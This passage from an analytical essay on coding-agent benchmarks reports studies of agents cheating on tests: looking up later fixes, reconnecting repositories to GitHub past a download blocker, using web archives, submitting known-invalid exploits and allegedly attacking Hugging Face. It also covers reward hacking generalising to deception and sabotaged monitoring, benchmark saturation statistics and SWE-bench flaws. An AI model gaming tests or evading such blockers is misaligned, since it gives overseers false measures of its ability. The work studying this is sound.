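Difficulty had a more consistent effect. Thaman also gave the models harder variants of the tasks, with the same shortcuts available. Successful honest solutions typically took 23 tool calls on these variants, up from 12 on the standard tasks. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain an increase in every model. When the steps had to be done in sequence, the rate jumped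 at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check itself. In SpecBench, the gap in the worst tenth of cases grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

If agents cheat mainly when they get stuck, a new model can look more honest than its predecessor on a fixed test because fewer of the tasks are hard for it. The cheating would return when developers gave it harder tasks. This fits Thaman's results, and it may partly explain why METR saw so much cheating on its longer tasks. But getting stuck can't explain all cheating, since Opus 4.8 looked up many fixes that it apparently didn't need.

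*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) tested nine models, including recent ones such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 20 tasks from three large projects: the Linux operating system, the video software ffmpeg and the compiler toolkit LLVM. Gui chose tasks that models solved on some attempts and failed on others. The agents could read the code but not change it, and they had no access to the projects' later history or to a network, so they could not look up the answers.

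Nearly every model looked for one anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and more models tended to try on harder tasks. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that ffmpeg's developers had fixed the bug, tried to download their code, searched the repository for later changes, and then worked out a fix itself. Some models searched far more often than others. MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched on nine of the ten tasks from ffmpeg and LLVM. Kimi K2.7 searched on only one, where looking through installed packages was arguably part of the job.

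Gui defines reward hacking so broadly that listing the contents of system directories can count as the most serious kind, although programmers often have innocent reasons to do it. Even so, Gui found no reward hacking in any of the 60 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, and concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. That conclusion is too strong, because Cursor's audit found that the same model had retrieved 63% of its successful solutions. Cursor ran the model at its highest reasoning setting, with web access and real edits to make, while Gui's agents only had to propose a plan. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

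The wording of the instructions may matter as much as the model. Ludwig and colleagues' paragraph cut attempts by 45 to 81 percentage points, but METR's requests in 2025 had little effect. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, seven leading agents reward-hacked in 57.1% of runs. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 points, and agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid.

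One possible reason is that Ludwig and colleagues listed the forbidden sources, which left an agent little room to decide that a search was acceptable, while METR's requests left the model to work out what counted as cheating. The studies also used different models and tasks, so a fair test would have to try both kinds of wording on the same models and tasks. Instructions can also increase cheating. Cursor saw more attempts to cheat when it told the model to keep working without stopping.

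Together, these studies don't show that newer models are generally more willing to cheat, but there is stronger evidence that they are getting better at it. The exploits Rogero collects progress from simple tricks to long, deliberate plans like the one on BrowseComp. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face and other organisations, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

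### How training reinforces exploits that succeed

A simple model shows how reinforcement learning can turn an occasional exploit into a habit. Suppose an agent uses an exploit on a task with probability $e$, and the exploit always works. Otherwise it works honestly and passes with probability $q$. Its average score on the task is $e+(1-e)q$. An attempt that uses the exploit scores 1, so it beats the average by

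$$1-\bigl[e+(1-e)q\bigr]=(1-e)(1-q).$$

Training strengthens a behaviour in proportion to this advantage and to how often the agent tries the behaviour. Suppose the agent uses the exploit in 5% of attempts. The advantage is then 0.095 on an easy task with $q=0.9$ and 0.855, nine times as large, on a hard task with $q=0.1$. An exploit therefore spreads fastest on tasks that the agent can't yet solve. Developers often remove easy tasks from training because these teach the model little, but exploits also have the least advantage on those tasks.

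Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, trained a model on software tasks from GitHub after deleting the branches, tags and links that could lead it to later changes. As training continued, the model found new exploits. It reconnected its copy of a project to GitHub, or downloaded the project again with general-purpose tools. The researchers could not turn off the network because the agents also needed it for legitimate work.

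Researchers added a blocker that rejects any command containing both a link to a code repository and a word associated with downloading, and tells the agent that the action is prohibited. They plotted the model's score on SWE-bench Verified against training steps, with and without the blocker. Without it, the model learned to retrieve answers through various Git commands as it became more capable, so its rising score no longer measured only its ability to repair software. With the blocker, the model learned to work for longer, and its average turns per task rose from 50 to 130.

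The researchers read trajectories from training with the blocker and concluded that it had effectively eliminated reward hacking. But the rule recognises only certain links and commands, so it could miss routes like the web archives and package registries that Poolside's agents turned to after their developers blocked GitHub.

Other developers report similar behavior. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a training experiment in which a Qwen model learned to look at later changes that the task designers had failed to delete. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents also copied the missing code from leftover build files and duplicate source folders. Both teams cleaned the environments in response.

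Gui argues that models learn to search for answers in training environments that leak them, and keep searching when there are none to find. This would explain the futile searches in Gui's own tests, but Gui did not observe how the models were trained. Thaman provides more direct evidence from two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned its later skills through reinforcement learning, had an exploit rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which learned them mainly from examples. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

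Learning to cheat on tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward hack during training on coding tasks also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, as Rogero summarises. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. *Inoculation prompting* worked better. In this method, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so a model that hacks is following its instructions. Nobody fully understands why this helps, and later work found gaps in the protection, so the Anthropic researchers recommend it only alongside other defences.

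## When has a benchmark run out of difficulty?

Even without cheating, agents can become so good at a test that it no longer measures their improvement. This can happen well below a perfect score. If a tenth of the tasks are faulty, no honest agent can score above 90%. Human performance is also a poor guide to when a test has run out of difficulty, since the test may still distinguish between two agents that both outperform people.

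Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if its top models are statistically tied and score near the ceiling. If they are tied well below it, the benchmark has *stagnated*, and a new kind of model may still outscore them. The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice because nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. Ott and colleagues mapped the same pattern of fast gains and plateaus in 2022, but without a numerical definition.

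### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues' index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, $s_1$ and $s_5$, with the gap that chance could produce. They take the standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ tasks to be

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=n^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary formula. They chose $\alpha=0.5$, which makes 400 tasks count as only 20. Their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and under the ordinary formula the largest would have had almost no error and so would hardly ever have counted as saturated. The gap is then divided by its own standard error to give $R$, and $R$ gives the index $S$:

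$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}.$$

An exact tie gives an index of $S=1$, and a gap of twice its standard error gives about 0.02. The researchers call an index below 0.01 very low, below 0.3 low, below 0.7 moderate, below 0.9 high, and anything above that very high.

The choice of $\alpha$ can change whether the same scores give a high or a low $S$. Suppose the best agent scores 0.90 and the fifth 0.86 on 400 tasks. With $\alpha=0.5$, the standard error of the gap is 0.103, so $R=0.39$ and $S=0.86$, which is high. With $\alpha=1$, the standard error is 0.023, so $R=1.74$ and $S=0.05$, which is low.

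The high reading is better here. Luck alone would spread the scores of five equally good agents. If their luck is independent, $R$ would average about 1.64 with $\alpha=1$, close to the observed 1.74. But $\alpha=0.5$ gets this case right only by treating 400 tasks as less informative than they are, which becomes a problem on larger tests. The table shows five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues discuss. The last two columns are calculated from their figures with $\alpha=1$.

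| Benchmark | Items | Gap in points | $S$ as published ($\alpha=0.5$) | $S$ with $\alpha=1$ | $R$ with $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.0002 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Below 0.0001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Below 0.0001 | 8.7 |

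Five equally capable models would produce an $R$ above 2.7 only about one time in twenty, so the leading models on LiveCodeBench probably differ in capability. The published index nevertheless rates the benchmark as highly saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their settings matter. Changing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 left the order of the 60 benchmarks they studied much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same category. Using the third-best model instead of the fifth gave the same correlation, and 48% stayed in the same category. They say that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring category, though in the table Math-500 and LiveCodeBench both move by three categories. The index is good for ranking benchmarks by how saturated they are, but to judge a single benchmark, it is better to check whether the gap is larger than equally good agents would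 produce.

The index also leaves out half of the definition. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leaders are always close to it. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe the benchmark as a case of stagnation.

### What predicts saturation

Of the 60 benchmarks, all text-based, 29 had a high or very high index. This share, nearly half, is rough because the count depends on the choice of $\alpha$ and includes some stagnated benchmarks.

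The best predictors were the benchmark's age and the size of its test set. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly because a larger $n$ lowers $S$ in the formula for any given gap. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated optimisation against a fixed target pushes the leaders' scores together. But old tests were written for weaker models, so the data would look much the same even if developers had never optimised for these benchmarks.

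Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no measurable difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were as saturated as those with multiple-choice answers. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which explained most of the difference.

The researchers also conclude that keeping the test data private does not prevent saturation, but their sample included only four private benchmarks, far too few to show this. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true rate among private benchmarks could be from about 7% to 93%. Private data can also prevent contamination without preventing saturation, since a capable enough agent can score near the maximum on a test it has never seen.

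Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age, although the researchers could not fully separate the effect of expert authorship from that of age. One of their examples of a durable benchmark was ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests. Its first version has since saturated. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the foundation behind the series, ten entries from June to November 2026 all score 98.5% on it.

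### What an improvement loop loses

Suppose a change to an agent removes a fifth of its failures. An agent that was solving 50% of its tasks gains ten points, but one that was solving 95% gains only one. If the true pass rates before and after are $p$ and $q$, and each version attempts its own $n$ tasks, the expected difference just reaches the usual 5% significance threshold when

$$n=1.96^2\,\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{(q-p)^2}.$$

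For 95% and 96%, this is $3.84\times 0.0859/0.0001$, or about 3,300 tasks per agent. Even with that many tasks, the better agent would fail to reach the threshold half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. The last column of the table gives the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

| Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Tasks per agent to reach the threshold | Tasks per agent for an 80% chance |
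|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 190 | 380 |
| 80% | 84% | 710 | 1,440 |
| 95% | 96% | 3,300 | 6,700 |
| 99% | 99.2% | 17,100 | 35,000 |

Running both versions on the same tasks helps, because then only the tasks where their results differ matter. If the new version solves everything the old one did plus one more task in every hundred, about 600 tasks are enough. The versions would differ on about six tasks, all in the new version's favour, and six coin flips all land the same way only about 3% of the time. But changes to an agent usually break something too. If the new version fixes 3% of the tasks and breaks 2%, the gain is still one point, but reaching the threshold takes about 1,900 tasks.

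A search over agent versions can pick a winner whose lead isn't statistically significant, but it too selects less well near the ceiling. In the earlier example of 80 versions that average 40% on 60 tasks, ability accounted for about 38% of the winner's lead. Suppose the versions differ in ability by just as much but average 95%. If ability and pass rate are related by the usual S-shaped curve, which flattens near the top, the spread in true pass rates shrinks from 5 points to about 1, while the noise shrinks only from 6.3 points to 2.8. Ability then accounts for about 11% of the winner's lead, and the search would need about five times as many tasks to select as well as it did at the 40% average.

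A test that is too hard has the same problem. When every version of the agent solves about 5% of the tasks, the differences between their scores are just as small and noisy.

### Are the tasks too easy, or is the scoring too coarse?

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that pass/fail scoring often causes saturation, which people usually try to fix with a harder benchmark. They sorted leading agents into *tiers*, groups whose members the benchmark cannot distinguish. The top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 formed a single tier, as did the top ten on SWE-bench Verified. The leaders on SWE-bench Verified were 3.6 points apart, but the test could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6.3 points.

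Dong and colleagues' best evidence comes from ALE-Bench, whose 40 programming contests award points for the quality of a solution. The contest scores split the top ten models into three tiers. They then rescored the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and all ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but pass-or-fail scoring did not record by how much.

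Raising the pass mark to match the contest winner separated the newest models into two tiers. But 89% of the models released before 2026 then scored zero on every problem, so their scores no longer differed. A single pass mark can separate models only within a narrow range of ability.

Dong and colleagues therefore propose a graded score. Let $J$ be the quantity that a task measures, such as speed, with $J_{\text{base}}$ the baseline and $J_{\text{ref}}$ the result of a human or expert. The score is

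$$\frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})},$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. If the expert doubled a program's speed, an agent that also doubles it scores 1, an agent that makes it four times as fast scores 2, and one that makes it eight times as fast scores 3. On ALE-Bench this score restored the three tiers. The maximum also limits what an exploit can earn. The kernel with a fake speed-up of 93,862 times would get no more than 3 on its task, whereas it would completely dominate an average of raw speed-ups.

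Graded scoring also revealed differences on Terminal-Bench. One of its tasks is to speed up a calculation used in choosing investments. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it in every run, but Opus 5's typical solution was 10.9 times as fast as the original, while the other two models' were 1.3 times as fast.

Graded scoring works only for tasks that measure a quantity. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 do so, but none of the 80 tasks they sampled from three other agent benchmarks did. A bug, for example, is usually either fixed or not. Even where graded scoring is possible, it doesn't always help. On MLE-bench, pass/fail scoring already separated the leaders well, and the graded score separated them less clearly because a few extreme results added noise.

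### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The ARC-AGI series shows how quickly a benchmark can go from too hard to too easy. Its tasks are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every task in version 2 was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

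When Chollet and colleagues introduced that version in *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. A public competition that year attracted 1,455 teams, and the winner reached 24%. By December, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. Scores rose from near zero to near the maximum in 18 months, with more than half of the increase coming in the seven months after December.

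Version 3 did not last as long. It consists of small games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score also depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. When *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%.

That result came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two setups for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed to do. In the adapted setup, the range was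 only 96.7% to 99.9%, so the games were saturated for this model there but still informative in the standard setup.

The choice of setup can change which model leads. ARC Prize's main table puts GPT-6.2 ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, by 100% to 97.7%. But the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives the standard scores as 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Fable 5.2 in two posts from November 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

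OpenAI had objected to the standard setup in July. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that commercial developers adapt their harnesses to each model. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. As quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize now reports both scores. Reporting both seems right because the adapted score is closer to what customers get, while the standard score compares models under the same conditions and still has room to rise.

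### Is saturation a success?

Developers often present saturation as an achievement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which it scored 98%. Presenting saturation this way is fair if the test was valid. For FrontierMath, there is outside evidence that the score reflects real ability, since the model had already helped solve open problems in mathematics.

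Many other benchmarks are less reliable. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems, such as contamination or wrong answers, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. In slides on the study, they call saturation on a benchmark with known flaws the worst case, because people may wrongly believe that the benchmark has settled a question about a capability.

Even a valid test covers only a limited range of tasks. ARC Prize considers GPT-6 Astra's result a major milestone, and by its measure the model used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels. But ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

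### Joining tests on one scale

Developers usually respond to saturation by moving to a new test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how that company ranks models, now lists Math-500, LiveCodeBench and the full Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy" evaluations. A new test, or one made harder during a run, distinguishes between agents again, but its scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Dong and colleagues examined 57 announcements of flagship models and found that only a third of the agent results could be compared with those of the same company's previous flagship.

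Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, tried to recover such comparisons by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains. It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $k_b$, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. In its simplest form, the expected score is

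$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 1, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have a slope of 2. A model with capability 3 scores 98.2% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. A model with capability 4 scores 99.8% and 88%, so the improvement is much easier to see on the hard benchmark. An older model with capability 2 scores 88% and 12%. Because it took both tests, its results help place them on the same scale, so a still older model that took only the easy test can be compared with the newest one.

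Ho and colleagues linked about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in this way. They estimated that the best models gained about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In tests on simulated data, the method reliably detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months.

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues admit is too simple. If one model is better at mathematics and another at repairing software, their places on the scale depend on which benchmarks are used to test them. The scale also inherits the faults of its benchmarks, so an exploit or a memorised answer counts as capability. Hard benchmarks are still necessary, because once the best models approach 100% on every benchmark, the formula can show that they are very capable but not how capable.

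METR has the same problem with its time horizons. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks. Within months, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the limit of what the expanded set could measure, at least if its successful cheating counted. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

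A joined scale is more useful for tracking progress over years than for choosing between two versions of one agent, which still requires a test that neither has mastered. METR used Epoch's index to track progress when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

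## Why did SWE-bench Verified stop being a useful measure?

SWE-bench Verified was the standard public benchmark for coding agents from 2024 until early 2026. Faulty tests, memorised answers and saturation all made it less useful. Memorised answers also made the faulty tests harder to notice, because models passed tasks that those tests should have made them fail.

### Five hundred checked tasks

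OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because the original SWE-bench made agents look less capable than they were. For example, one of the original tasks is about a setting in the machine-learning library scikit-learn that the code ignored. The hidden test passes only if the patched code issues a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent never sees.

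To remove such tasks, 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original 2,294. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution. A single rating of 2 or more was enough to drop a task, and 68.3% of the tasks failed the screening. OpenAI then chose 500 of the remaining tasks. It included as many as it could that would take a developer over an hour, but found only 45, and drew the rest at random.

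GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the old one. Part of the rise came from the new set's larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected after removing impossible tasks. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen these public projects in training.

Developers soon began optimising for SWE-bench Verified. The Darwin Gödel Machine used 200 of the benchmark's tasks to select agents, and model developers competed for the highest score. The table combines figures from OpenAI, dated scores collected by There's An AI For That, a LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. The developers used different harnesses, so small differences in score mean little.

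| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| About August 2025 | Best model at the time | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% |

### The audit of February 2026

After the record score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only six points in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and a second team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks were so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

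The faults it describes mostly cause the tests to reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details of the code that a correct solution need not have. For example, one task is to add support for type annotations to a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the description doesn't ask for. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the human developers had fixed all three at once.

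The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 struggled with, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. o3 solved the other 362 consistently, so their tests can't reject every solution, but they could accept bad ones. An audit of failures is a poor way to find such lax tests, because they let bad solutions pass. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers instead reviewed patches that the grader had accepted.

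The 2024 screening was designed to catch strict tests but missed many of them, probably in part because reviewers had to imagine the reasonable solutions that a test might reject. By 2026, strong models had produced many such solutions.

### What the errors do to the score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Ten reject every honest solution, ten accept any patch, and the other 80 work properly. An agent that can solve half of all tasks passes 40 of the working ones, all ten that accept any patch, and none of the ten that reject honest solutions, so it scores 50%. The score looks accurate because the two errors happen to cancel.

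An agent that can solve 90% of tasks passes 72 of the 80 sound tasks and all ten lax ones, so it scores 82%. A 40-point improvement in the share of tasks an agent can solve raises its score by only 32 points. A perfect agent scores 90%, so any higher score is evidence of memorized solutions or exploits. An agent that scores 97% must have passed at least seven of the ten tasks that no honest solution can pass.

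If all 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, a model working honestly could score at most 83.6%. That limit fits the slowdown near 81% but not the later scores. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, or 485 of the 500 tasks, which must include at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lower error rate of 5–10%, which would limit honest scores to between 90% and 95%, but six models on Vals AI's list score above 95%.

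Some of these passes are probably legitimate. OpenAI's auditors called the tasks extremely difficult *or* impossible, and an agent can pass an extremely difficult task without cheating. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation, so an agent might choose it by chance. A thorough agent might also notice and fix the two SymPy bugs that its instructions left out. Luck and thoroughness are much less likely to account for nearly all of the 67.

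High scores are also hard to interpret because the benchmark's ceiling is unknown. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion used an unpublished method to convert scores into time horizons, and calculated that the rise from 80.8% to 93.9% lengthened the 50% horizon from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because, without a known saturation point, the results "could really be anything".

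### How much did the models remember?

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which isn't clearly specified in the task description. According to the model's reasoning, Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1, and hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

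OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about every task in the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the answers and 15 turns to find prompts that would draw out details, while another model judged how much the responses revealed. All three models revealed some details. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact class, method and condition that developers had added to Django.

This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but the examples vary in strength. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy word for word. The human fix deleted those lines, so they were already in the older version of the project that the agent receives. It was also clear from the prompt that the fix stopped the behaviour in question. Opus 4.5 had certainly memorised Astropy's source code, but that is weaker evidence that it had memorised the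 fix.

OpenAI doesn't report what share of the tasks each model had memorised, or how many points this added to its score. Memorisation matters most where the tests are faulty. If a model can solve a properly tested task anyway, remembering the answer doesn't raise its score, but on the `edit_only` task, remembering a name can decide whether it passes. As honest agents approached the ceiling, the differences between their scores therefore depended more and more on what each had seen in training.

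Anthropic disputes that memorization explains the jump to 93.9%. According to a summary of the Mythos Preview system card on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's website, a Claude model estimated the probability that each patch was memorized. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. This method should catch a patch copied from memory, but it could easily miss one in which the model reproduced a single memorized parameter name and wrote the rest itself.

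There is good evidence that much of the rise in scores reflected real improvement. In Vals AI's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 40% of the tasks that would take a person one to four hours, and Opus 5 solved 90%. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45 of the tasks rated at over an hour, but missed a few of the easiest ones. When a model fails about as often on 15-minute repairs as on half-day ones, its remaining failures are more likely to come from bad tests or bad luck than from the difficulty of the tasks.

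OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make rivals look better. Anthropic held the record at the time, but some of OpenAI's clearest evidence of contamination came from OpenAI's own model. Anthropic was still reporting scores on the benchmark in July, and described each task as "verified by human engineers as solvable". Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and Vals AI has archived it as saturated.

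### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, announced the same switch for its public dashboard in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark meant to fix three faults in SWE-bench Verified. The first is that many of the older benchmark's tasks are easy, with 161 of the 500 needing changes to only one or two lines. Every task in the new benchmark needs changes to at least 10 lines, and the average is 107 lines across four files.

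To limit contamination, they chose public projects with *copyleft* licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expected AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. They also bought private code from start-ups. The 1,865 tasks are divided into a public set of 731, a commercial set of 276 whose code stays private, and a held-out set of 858 to detect overfitting to the public set.

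To stop tests from rejecting good solutions, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions the tests would call. This would have fixed the `get_annotation` task.

GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public set and 15.7% on the commercial set. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could harder code in the commercial set, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

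OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for less than a year. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting point depends on the setup, since Deng and colleagues list 43.6% for the best early model. OpenAI audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

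This time, some tasks were too easy to pass and others too hard. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The other faulty tasks, about 25% of the total, had different main faults, such as strict tests or misleading instructions. If no honest solution could pass those tasks, the highest honest score would be about 75%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% in Cursor's sealed harness, just below that limit, though this may be a coincidence.

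The licences seem to have reduced contamination. OpenAI's earlier probes found much less of it than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But a licence can't stop an agent from finding the fix online or in the project's history during the test.

### DeepSWE

Datacurve, a start-up, released the DeepSWE benchmark in May 2026. Its developers wrote 113 new tasks for 91 open-source projects instead of collecting old repairs from GitHub. They never submitted the solutions to those projects, so there was no published fix to memorise or look up. Each task has its own hand-written tests, which, according to Epoch AI, check what the program does rather than how the agent wrote it.

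DeepSWE's tasks are also larger than SWE-bench Pro's. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the reference solutions add 668 lines on average, compared with 120 in SWE-bench Pro, although the instructions are less than half as long. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE.

Datacurve compared the two graders on 30 random tasks from each benchmark, using a language model to judge whether each patch worked. SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24%, while the rates for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has a commercial interest in this result, and nobody outside the company had reproduced it when VentureBeat reported it. But OpenAI's audit supports the SWE-bench Pro findings.

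The first version of DeepSWE still graded the agent's work in the environment where the agent had produced it, which was a familiar weakness. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes a revision three weeks later that copies only the agent's final changes into a clean container and records each test's result by name, so an agent can't raise its score by making tests disappear. The revision also removed some unreliable tests. Most scores moved by a few points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%.

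DeepSWE has fixed more of the old problems than SWE-bench Pro did, and scores on it can still rise. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists a best score of 79.0%, by Meta's Muse Wonder in October, compared with 70% for the leader in May. The benchmark is less good at ranking the leaders, because the top five scores are within 3.5 points of one another, or four tasks out of 113, and each has a standard error of nearly four points. Some of the entries also used different harnesses, which makes their scores harder to compare.

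Datacurve has published the whole dataset and every trajectory, which lets others check its results. This also puts worked solutions on the web, where future models can train on them.

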